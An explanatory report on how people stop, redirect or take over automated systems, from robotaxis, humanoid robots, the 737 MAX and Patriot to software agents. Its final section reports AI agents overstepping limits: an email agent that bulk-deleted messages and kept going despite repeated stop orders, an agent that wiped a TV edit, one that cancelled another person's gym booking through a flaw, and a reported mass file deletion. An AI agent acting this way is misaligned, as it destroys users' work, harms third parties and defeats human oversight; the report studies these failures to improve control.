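Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a statement that Smith quotes, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested a confirmation check first. The power failure caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies. Before Waymo published this explanation, Smith had suggested three possible causes: a loss of wireless communication, cars that rejected the agents' advice,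 and a poor system for handling more requests than the agents could answer. Waymo's account supports the third.

A company can have plenty of agents on an ordinary day and far too few in a power cut. As an invented example, suppose that on an ordinary day 70 agents support 3,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet sends 50 requests a minute, and the agents can answer 140. On average, 25 agents are busy, and hardly any car has to wait.

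Now the power fails in an area with 600 of the cars. Each car drives for two minutes between dark signals and requests a check at every one. The other 2,400 cars still send about 40 requests a minute, so the agents can answer only 100 a minute from the affected area. Each of the 600 cars therefore gets an answer every six minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, half a minute with an agent and three and a half minutes in the queue. At any moment, about 400 of the 600 cars are standing at junctions.

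| Situation | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Requests the agents can answer per minute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 70 agents | 50 | 140 | Almost none |
| Power cut, 70 agents | 280 | 140 | 3.5 minutes |
| Power cut, 105 agents | 280 | 210 | 1 minute |
| Power cut, 70 agents, cars check at one dark signal in four | 111 | 140 | Almost none |

In this example, hiring 50% more agents still leaves cars waiting a minute at each junction, but reducing the number of checks almost eliminates the queue. The ordinary staffing calculation fails because it treats requests as independent. Here all the extra requests had one cause, so the company could have answered most of them together by notifying every car in the area that the signals had failed. A single answer can be wrong for some junctions, such as those where a police officer is directing traffic, so cars would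 still need to request help when they detected something else unusual.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If five are in a line, answering the fifth first frees none of them, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road clears. Agents would do better to start with the car at the front, which requires software that tracks which cars are blocking others. California requires companies to describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many agents must be available, but it sets no minimum number.

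### The California freeway ban

More agents would not help if a car never sends a request. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic behind their cars while debris was cleared ahead. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how officers blocked it with their patrol cars, one of which swerved into the gap. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or afterwards.

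The construction workers and officers knew that the road was closed, and sometimes the passenger knows too. A passenger interviewed in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) said that on Route 101 in May he could see signs, lights and cones as his Waymo drove through them into a work zone and sped up. If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to contact an agent. People at the roadside can then correct the car only if they have their own way to reach it, and on Interstate 280 the quickest way was to put a patrol car in front of the vehicle.

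On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. In a statement carried by MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the agency called the repeated incursions into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had paused freeway trips in May, updated its software and resumed the trips in late July. In June it had also filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

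Waymo replied that the November incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway trips in its other markets. It also says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. That figure helps in judging the cars' overall safety, but not much in judging the risk to road workers, since presumably very few of those miles pass through closed work zones.

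The ban is itself a blunt way to redirect a whole fleet. It keeps the cars away from freeway workers by stopping every freeway trip in the state, including the great majority that would have met no closure. It also took effect six days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable for lifting it.

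### Closing an area to the whole fleet

In an emergency, California officials can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" identifying an area by street address, junction or coordinates. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must direct its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies.

One message closing an area can redirect hundreds of cars, even if none of them has detected a problem. In San Francisco, such a closure could have kept more cars out of the area that had lost power. It would have helped less with cars already stuck at junctions, and a car stranded halfway through a U-turn, as in Austin, may be unable to leave when ordered to.

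The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, so a company can issue it on time while some of its cars are still inside the closed area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter duty, under which cars inside the area must exit and no others may enter. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of the closed area to match state law, after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law did.

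A car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so if officials close only the block around a fire, a car a kilometre away can reach it before the company has sent the order. Officials should draw the boundary well outside the danger, though a larger area diverts more cars onto the surrounding streets. They also need to prepare in advance, because a company has up to 30 business days to give an agency the information it needs to start sending these messages. An agency that first asks for it during a wildfire may get it too late.

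This system does not suit planned roadworks well, because the rules define an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence. For planned closures, companies must have a process for keeping their maps up to date, which must include considering reliable public information "when appropriate". Requiring companies to load published closures before each trip would address incidents like the one in Burlingame more directly. The cars would still have to recognise work zones with their sensors, because crews sometimes move their cones without updating the published plan.

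### Direct lines and manual controls

California also requires companies to let emergency responders reach an operator without waiting for the car to send a request. The company must have a dedicated telephone line, and staff who understand the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a responder beside it reach these staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it.

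All these emergency requirements apply to driverless cars from 1 July 2026, so they were in force before the November incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that date. The DMV adopted the wider set of rules on 28 April, and some took effect immediately. The section on remote assistants gives no later start date. None of these rules apply in Texas, where the robotaxi blocked the ambulance.

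Thirty seconds is reasonable for a car that has stopped in the wrong place but far too long for one that is about to pass a police line. At 65 mph, a car travels 870 metres in that time, and an officer holding back traffic may not have a hand free for the telephone. So even after July, when the officers on Interstate 280 had a legal channel to Waymo, they probably could not use it.

Manual controls let a responder act on what they can see without explaining it to anyone. The Almanac reported that on 30 August a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, and highway patrol officers escorted stranded drivers back the wrong way along the southbound side to reach an exit. A Waymo carrying a passenger at first tried to continue south, and an officer had to take over. Driving it manually was a quick solution because the officers' instructions contradicted the road markings and the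 map.

One reason to have remote staff unlock a car's controls is that a car anyone could take over quickly would also be easy to steal. In Austin, unlocking took about 30 seconds, less time than the officer then needed to disengage the system and drive away. Training could shorten the officer's part. California requires companies to train police and firefighters to use any override system their cars have, but it does not require the cars to have one. If a car has no steering wheel or other manual controls, responders will have to rely on remote staff to move it.

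## Can a person stop the system or take the controls in time?

A machine's manual control may be a red button, a brake pedal or a switch. Whether using it prevents harm depends on how the machine responds and how many seconds remain.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by when the power goes off. The table's second column is based on the three definitions in *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots.

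| Category | What happens | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The machine comes to rest quickly without power, or has brakes that clamp when the power fails | Heavy parts keep coasting, or a raised load drops |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Powered braking is much quicker than coasting | The fault is in the controls that do the braking |
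| 2 | The machine stops, and the power stays on | Someone wants a short pause with the load held in place | Someone reaches into a machine that a fault could restart |

Suppose a large saw blade coasts for 40 seconds after the power goes off, but its motor can brake it in four. For a worker whose sleeve is caught, a category 1 stop, which brakes the blade before cutting the power, is then much safer than cutting the power immediately, provided the motor controls still work. If they have failed, the blade may keep turning under power. A timer that cuts the power after, say, five seconds limits that risk. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection.

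The standard excerpted in JVL's motor manual *Emergency stop considerations* requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motors live, so the machine can move again. The manufacturer chooses between categories 0 and 1 after assessing the machine's risks. The emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode.

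### When stopping is dangerous

These rules suit a machine that is safe without power. A two-legged humanoid robot usually isn't, because it needs its motors to stay upright. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering body IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that a humanoid may topple when the power is off, even if every joint is braked. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If one fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could land on anyone standing within 1.6 metres.

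A category 2 stop would keep the robot on its feet, but it is not allowed as an emergency stop. The obvious compromise is a category 1 stop in which the robot first moves to a posture it can hold without power. Agility Robotics has built something similar into Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid it unveiled in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. But sitting down takes time and moves the limbs, which is fine when a person is coming round a corner but bad when someone's hand is already caught in a joint. Prather and Keller raise this problem too. Most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards, yet a walking humanoid may have to swing an arm or take another step to avoid falling.

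A car stays upright without power, but it may stop in a dangerous place. Suppose a driverless car halts in a motorway lane and the driver behind is travelling at 30 metres per second. If she takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, she travels 45 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so she needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until she is 100 metres away, she hits it at about 15 metres per second.

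Car engineers aim for a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach in the circumstances, which may still be high. A car with a failing sensor might reach the next exit, while one that has lost its steering can only brake in its lane.

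An autonomous vehicle can also cause harm while moving to a safe place to stop. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres. Moving out of the lane is normally right after a minor collision, but the software had missed that the woman was under the car. Any bystander could see this, but nobody had time to tell the car to stay where it was.

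An aeroplane's equivalent of an emergency stop is to divert and land, which may take many minutes. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for each robot, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers a suitable response. For example, a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil should probably put the pan down before stopping. The operator can then press one button without having to work out in an emergency which kind of stop is safe.

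### A safety standard for humanoid robots

No finished international safety standard covers robots that have to balance. A proposal for one, published by the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the main standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover factories.

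The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was at the committee draft stage by June 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says it will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not in homes. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. A final version is therefore unlikely before about mid-2028.

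China is working on a broader set of rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that covers testing, identification codes, safety and ethics, and also has 2028 as its target. Manufacturers are not waiting for these rules, and the same ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July 2026.

The hardest technical problem is how to measure balance. Safety engineers normally rate a protective function by its dangerous failures per hour, which works for a relay that wears out at random. A humanoid can fall even when every part is working, because the floor is wet or the load shifts. Prather and Keller therefore want tests that measure how often a robot succeeds at set tasks. A robot that recovers from 99.9% of stumbles but stumbles 20 times a day will fall about once every 50 days. In September 2025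 they found no published test methods for humanoids that would give even the recovery rate.

### The time budget for a takeover

A safe stop still has to begin early enough. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a failing autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before a person corrects it. The links in the chain behind an override use up that time, so the override prevents harm only if

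notice + understand + decide + send + act < time to harm.

The best measurements come from drivers of cars that steer and brake by themselves until the software requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which includes the time spent noticing, understanding and deciding. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

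Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stalled lorry. It keeps its speed until the driver takes over and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Sending the command takes almost no time, since she is in the car. At the average takeover time, the car travels 82 metres before she touches the pedal. Braking takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. She therefore needs a warning at least 157 metres before the lorry, a distance the car would cover in 5.2 seconds at its original speed.

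The table shows how much warning slower drivers need. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed lognormal distribution of takeover times (one with a long tail of slow responses), with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6.

| Warning before the car would reach the lorry | Distance to the lorry | Longest takeover time that avoids a crash | Drivers who are too slow |
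|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 2.5 seconds | 44% |
| 7 seconds | 210 m | 4.5 seconds | 13% |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 7.5 seconds | 2% |
| 15 seconds | 450 m | 12.5 seconds | 0.2% |

Researchers commonly test a 7-second warning, and the studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. The average takeover time is a poor basis for choosing a warning time, because some real takeovers take much longer. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long a given driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the takeover time.

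The car can slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes at only 3 metres per second squared from the moment of the warning, it stops in 150 metres without help. A 5-second warning is then enough even if the driver is asleep, although the car ends up stopped in its lane.

A driver may also lack full control when making the first input. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 810 metres in that time.

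Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from real roads, recorded by 364 drivers whose cars had driver-assistance systems, which drivers must supervise at all times. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

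Good braking can produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that drivers made matters worse. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second, the time to collision dips to 3.9 seconds and then rises, and the car stops closing with 15 metres to spare. Wang and Zhou also have no record of what the assistance system would have done if the driver had left it on. Their result is better evidence that danger continues for a second or two after a person takes control, so automatic emergency braking should stay ready during that time.

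In some cases, the system also apparently lacked information. Reviewers watched 323 clips in which a car was closing rapidly on the one ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle in front was plainly visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data.

### Why people who only monitor lose awareness and skill

Takeover experiments usually give the driver a warning. An operator who has to notice a fault without one has a harder task. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

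People can fail to intervene in time partly because their attention is elsewhere. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple simulator by hand while an automatic system watched the engines for faults. They caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the engines did well, so the problem came from having other work and a system that seemed dependable enough to ignore.

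Automation also weakens operators' understanding. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide by themselves. They had noticed the facts about as well as people who had done the task by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. A display that shows such an operator more data would therefore not necessarily help.

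Operators lose some skills faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A company that trains its operators only to use the controls may therefore be training skills they would have kept anyway.

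More reliable automation can still be safer, even if it makes its operator less attentive. Suppose a system has 100 faults a year and its operator misses 10% of them, so ten do harm. If a better system has only ten faults a year, but the operator becomes so inattentive that she misses half, five do harm. A company that assumed she would still catch 90% would have expected only one.

Practice can recover some of the lost attention. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took back the monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Companies can also insert simulated faults into quiet shifts, which also lets them measure how many the operators miss.

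### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners noticed that something was wrong and used the controls to try to counter it. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The MAX's engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this. If a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

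On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The captain reversed the movement with electric trim switches on his control column, but MCAS began again five seconds after he released them. This cycle happened more than 20 times. The captain then gave the controls to the first officer, who used the switches only briefly each time, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

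An override that has to be repeated fails if the operator falls slightly short each time. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2, the stabiliser is half a degree further out of position after each cycle, and 4 degrees out after eight.

The pilots had a more lasting control in two switches between them, which cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had used the switches on the same aircraft the evening before, with the same fault, and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and Boeing expected crews to recognise its effects as a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS instead stopped and started, while several other warnings were active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the automatic trim from lowering the nose, but Boeing had removed that protection for MCAS.

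After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about the switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them when MCAS lowered the nose shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. With the motor off, the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed.

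| Control | Was it obvious? | Did it move the aircraft as intended? | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column back | Yes | Only until the stabiliser had moved too far | No |
| Electric trim switches | Yes | Yes | No, MCAS could resume after 5 seconds |
| Cut-off switches and hand wheel | Not to the crew of flight 610 | Not at flight 302's speed | Yes, until someone restored the power |

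Each control failed at least one of these tests, and failing one is enough to make an override inadequate. An operator who can't find the override in time will not use it. An override that can't change the machine's motion achieves nothing. The captain of Qantas flight 72, for example, had an obvious control, his sidestick, but it had no effect during the critical seconds. If the machine resumes by itself, the operator has to override it repeatedly while also diagnosing the fault. An override therefore has to be obvious, physically effective and lasting, even in the worst conditions in which anyone will need it.

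"Obvious" is the easiest of these for a designer to misjudge. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends making an important signal stand out from the background and from every other signal that may be present. This advice is based on published research and practitioners' feedback, not accident statistics, but it fits the Lion Air cockpit well. A committee of the US House of Representatives also found that the safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond to a fault like this within about 4 seconds, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 in a simulator. By then MCAS could complete a full movement of the stabiliser, and the pilot called the result catastrophic.

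A lasting override should also leave the operator the controls they still need. The cut-off switches on the MAX disabled both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim. Earlier 737s had a separate switch for the automatic trim alone, which would have let the crew of flight 302 stop MCAS and still use electric trim. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column.

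### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, identifies them and can fire with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait. Its identification equipment was apparently not working, and Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

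The crew had a minute to veto the computer's classification, which is long by a car driver's standards, but they had almost no independent evidence for doing so. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to headquarters and a poorer picture of nearby air traffic.

On 2 April, another battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how the battery was ordered to bring its launchers to "ready". The people involved meant to prepare for a decision, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The crew did not realise that keeping the launchers on standby had been their way of preventing the system from firing.

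The crews might have trusted the display less if they had considered how rare real targets were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks in the campaign and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. Nearly a third of its missile alarms would then have been for friendly aircraft, even though it classified 99.99% of flights correctly. In the actual campaign, Patriot batteries engaged the nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their targets were friendly.

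Waiting would not always have been right, since a real missile could have killed the crew. The better remedy was to give the crew a second source of information before the alarm, and to reserve automatic fire for attacks too large for people to handle one target at a time.

### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

Sometimes the machine has better information than the person, who has no time to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and warns the pilot if a crash is imminent. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up at about 5 g and hands control back.

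The pilot may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. In 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona fainted during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive at close to the speed of sound. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

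A person outside the cockpit could rarely do this job. An aircraft diving at 45° at 250 metres per second loses 177 metres of height every second, and a 5 g pull-out takes roughly another 450 metres. Starting the pull-out two seconds late adds 354 metres. The instructor also had only a voice link to an unconscious man, so he had no way to move the controls.

The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and by 2021 had credited it with saving at least ten pilots. Its overrides, unlike most, are fairly easy to judge afterwards, because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading seconds before it would have crashed.

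Auto-GCAS and MCAS both push an aircraft's nose in a direction the pilot has not chosen. Auto-GCAS warns first, waits until almost the last moment and acts for only a few seconds. Its engineers ranked preventing crashes below avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system they found a nuisance, as some truck drivers do with automatic brakes.

The pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. This is useful if the pilot has information the system lacks, for instance that its map or position is wrong. The switch is already under the pilot's fingers, and its effect lasts for as long as the pilot holds it. An unconscious pilot can't hold it down, so the system keeps control, but a disoriented pilot who is sure that the ground is somewhere else can still override the system.

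## How is a software agent stopped or redirected?

A software agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system. The model only produces text. A program reads this text, carries out the action it specifies, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again for the next step. An operator can therefore either send the model a message, which works only if the model reads and follows it, or prevent the program, the computer or an outside service from carrying out the model's actions.

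Suppose a bookkeeper has told an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices, one every 20 seconds. After it has paid 12, a supplier phones to warn her that a fraudster is sending invoices in the supplier's name that list a different bank account. The agent cannot detect the fraud from the invoices, which look normal.

### Six ways to intervene

| Command | What it does | What it leaves unfinished |
|---|---|---|
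| Interrupt the run | Ends the model's current work | The 12 payments stay sent, and background jobs may keep running |
| Correct it midway | Adds a message, such as "skip this supplier", for the model to read | The step under way may finish first, and the model may not follow the message |
| Take over the browser | Lets her click and type in the agent's place | The agent's record of the page is out of date when she hands back control |
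| Withdraw credentials | Makes the bank refuse the agent's log-in | The agent keeps running and may try another route |
| Halt the process | Shuts down the program on the computer | Work may be half done, and jobs on other computers continue |
| Undo | Restores a copy or reverses a transaction | Emails that people have already read, and money that the recipient won't return |

Interrupting a software agent is like stopping a physical machine, correcting it is like redirecting one, and using the browser oneself is like taking over the controls. Halting the process is closest to destroying a machine, but it is usually a much smaller loss because the operator can start the program again. Undoing an action has no counterpart among the commands for rockets and drones.

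If the bookkeeper interrupts the agent during the thirteenth payment, the bank may already have accepted the payment even though the agent has not recorded it. The agent might then pay the same invoice twice after a restart, so she should check the bank's list of payments before restarting it. *Panic Stop*, a page in the manual for the agent program GoClaw, warns that a stop cannot recall a network request already sent or reverse a finished command. GoClaw's stop phrases work only in chat channels, so they do not stop runs that a timer or another program started.

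The command "stop" has different effects in different agent programs. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, a message containing only that word aborts the current run, but the user has to ask the agent to kill a background process, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. In Nous Research's agent Hermes, "/stop" kills all running background processes, according to the *Slash Commands Reference*. GoClaw's "/stop" cancels the session gracefully and is meant for less urgent cases. A person who switches between these agents has to learn what each command does, whereas a factory worker can rely on a standard that defines an emergency stop.

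A correction that arrives in time preserves more of the work than a stop. By default, OpenClaw passes a message sent during a run to the model at its next step, so the bookkeeper's warning would arrive after one more payment at most. If the user had set OpenClaw to hold messages until the run ends, the warning would arrive more than nine minutes later, after the agent had paid the other 28 invoices. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a version that shortens the delay for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by letting users correct it before it finishes its response. Even a timely correction may fail, since agents in the web-task experiments described earlier often kept relying on outdated assumptions after users changed their instructions.

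Withdrawing the agent's bank log-in blocks its access to the bank account even if the model ignores every message, because the bank enforces the block. The agent may keep access for a while, since many services issue access tokens that stay valid until they expire. It can also still use its other accounts.

Halting the process stops the model and the program together, but the effect may not last. In the September 2026 version of OpenClaw, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. Although this is useful after a power cut, it is dangerous when the shutdown was deliberate, so a user who has halted a task should check that it will not resume. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had a similar problem, because the effect of their trim switches ended when the pilots let go.

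Undoing what an agent has done depends on a copy that somebody made beforehand, or on other people's cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show, erasing months of work. Willison (2026) quotes an account of an OpenClaw agent that found a gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. The user could stop the agent but needed the gym to restore that person's place.

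Agents can also act faster than anybody can stop them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted files at that rate, about 466 a second. A person who noticed within ten seconds and needed five more to halt the process would still have lost about 7,000 files. For fast and destructive actions, slowing the agent down or making it move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them helps more than a quicker stop button.

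### The email agent that kept deleting

In posts that Willison reproduced on 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a failed attempt to stop OpenClaw. She had told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction.

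A screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash old emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she killed all the processes on that computer.

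Her original rule was an instruction to the model, so it stopped working once it was missing from the text the model read. Her later messages should have been more reliable, because OpenClaw's Gateway, the program that passes messages between chat apps and the model, handles some commands itself (OpenClaw, *Slash commands*). If a message matches a stop phrase, the Gateway aborts the run regardless of what the model would have done.

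But the program has to recognise the phrase. A test version from OpenClaw (2026), numbered for the day after Yue's posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases. The program had therefore probably treated at least those two of her messages as ordinary conversation and left the response to the model. All three of her orders are on the current list.

A longer list does not solve the problem, because the whole message still has to match. A worried user might well type "Stop deleting my emails", which is not on the list. The match is strict so that a request to stop sending a weekly summary does not abort an unrelated task. A stop button in the chat app would avoid the ambiguity if it sent its signal to the program and not to the model.

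When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence, because a model can produce such an admission after being reminded of a rule, whether or not the rule was in its context when it acted. Yue was not sure of the full cause either. She wrote in a follow-up, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

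An enforced limit would have worked under either explanation. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed to read her emails but not delete them. If she had given it read-only access, the email service would have blocked every deletion, no matter how the model interpreted her instructions or whether it forgot them. Similarly, the bookkeeper could have the bank hold any payment to a new account until she approves it.

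### How often people approve and interrupt

Yue gave her agent a bigger job after it did well on a smaller one. Anthropic's measurements suggest that people commonly give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

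Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. But part of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have switched approvals off can no longer reject a bad action when asked to approve it, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic's report, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to set it up the way they wanted.

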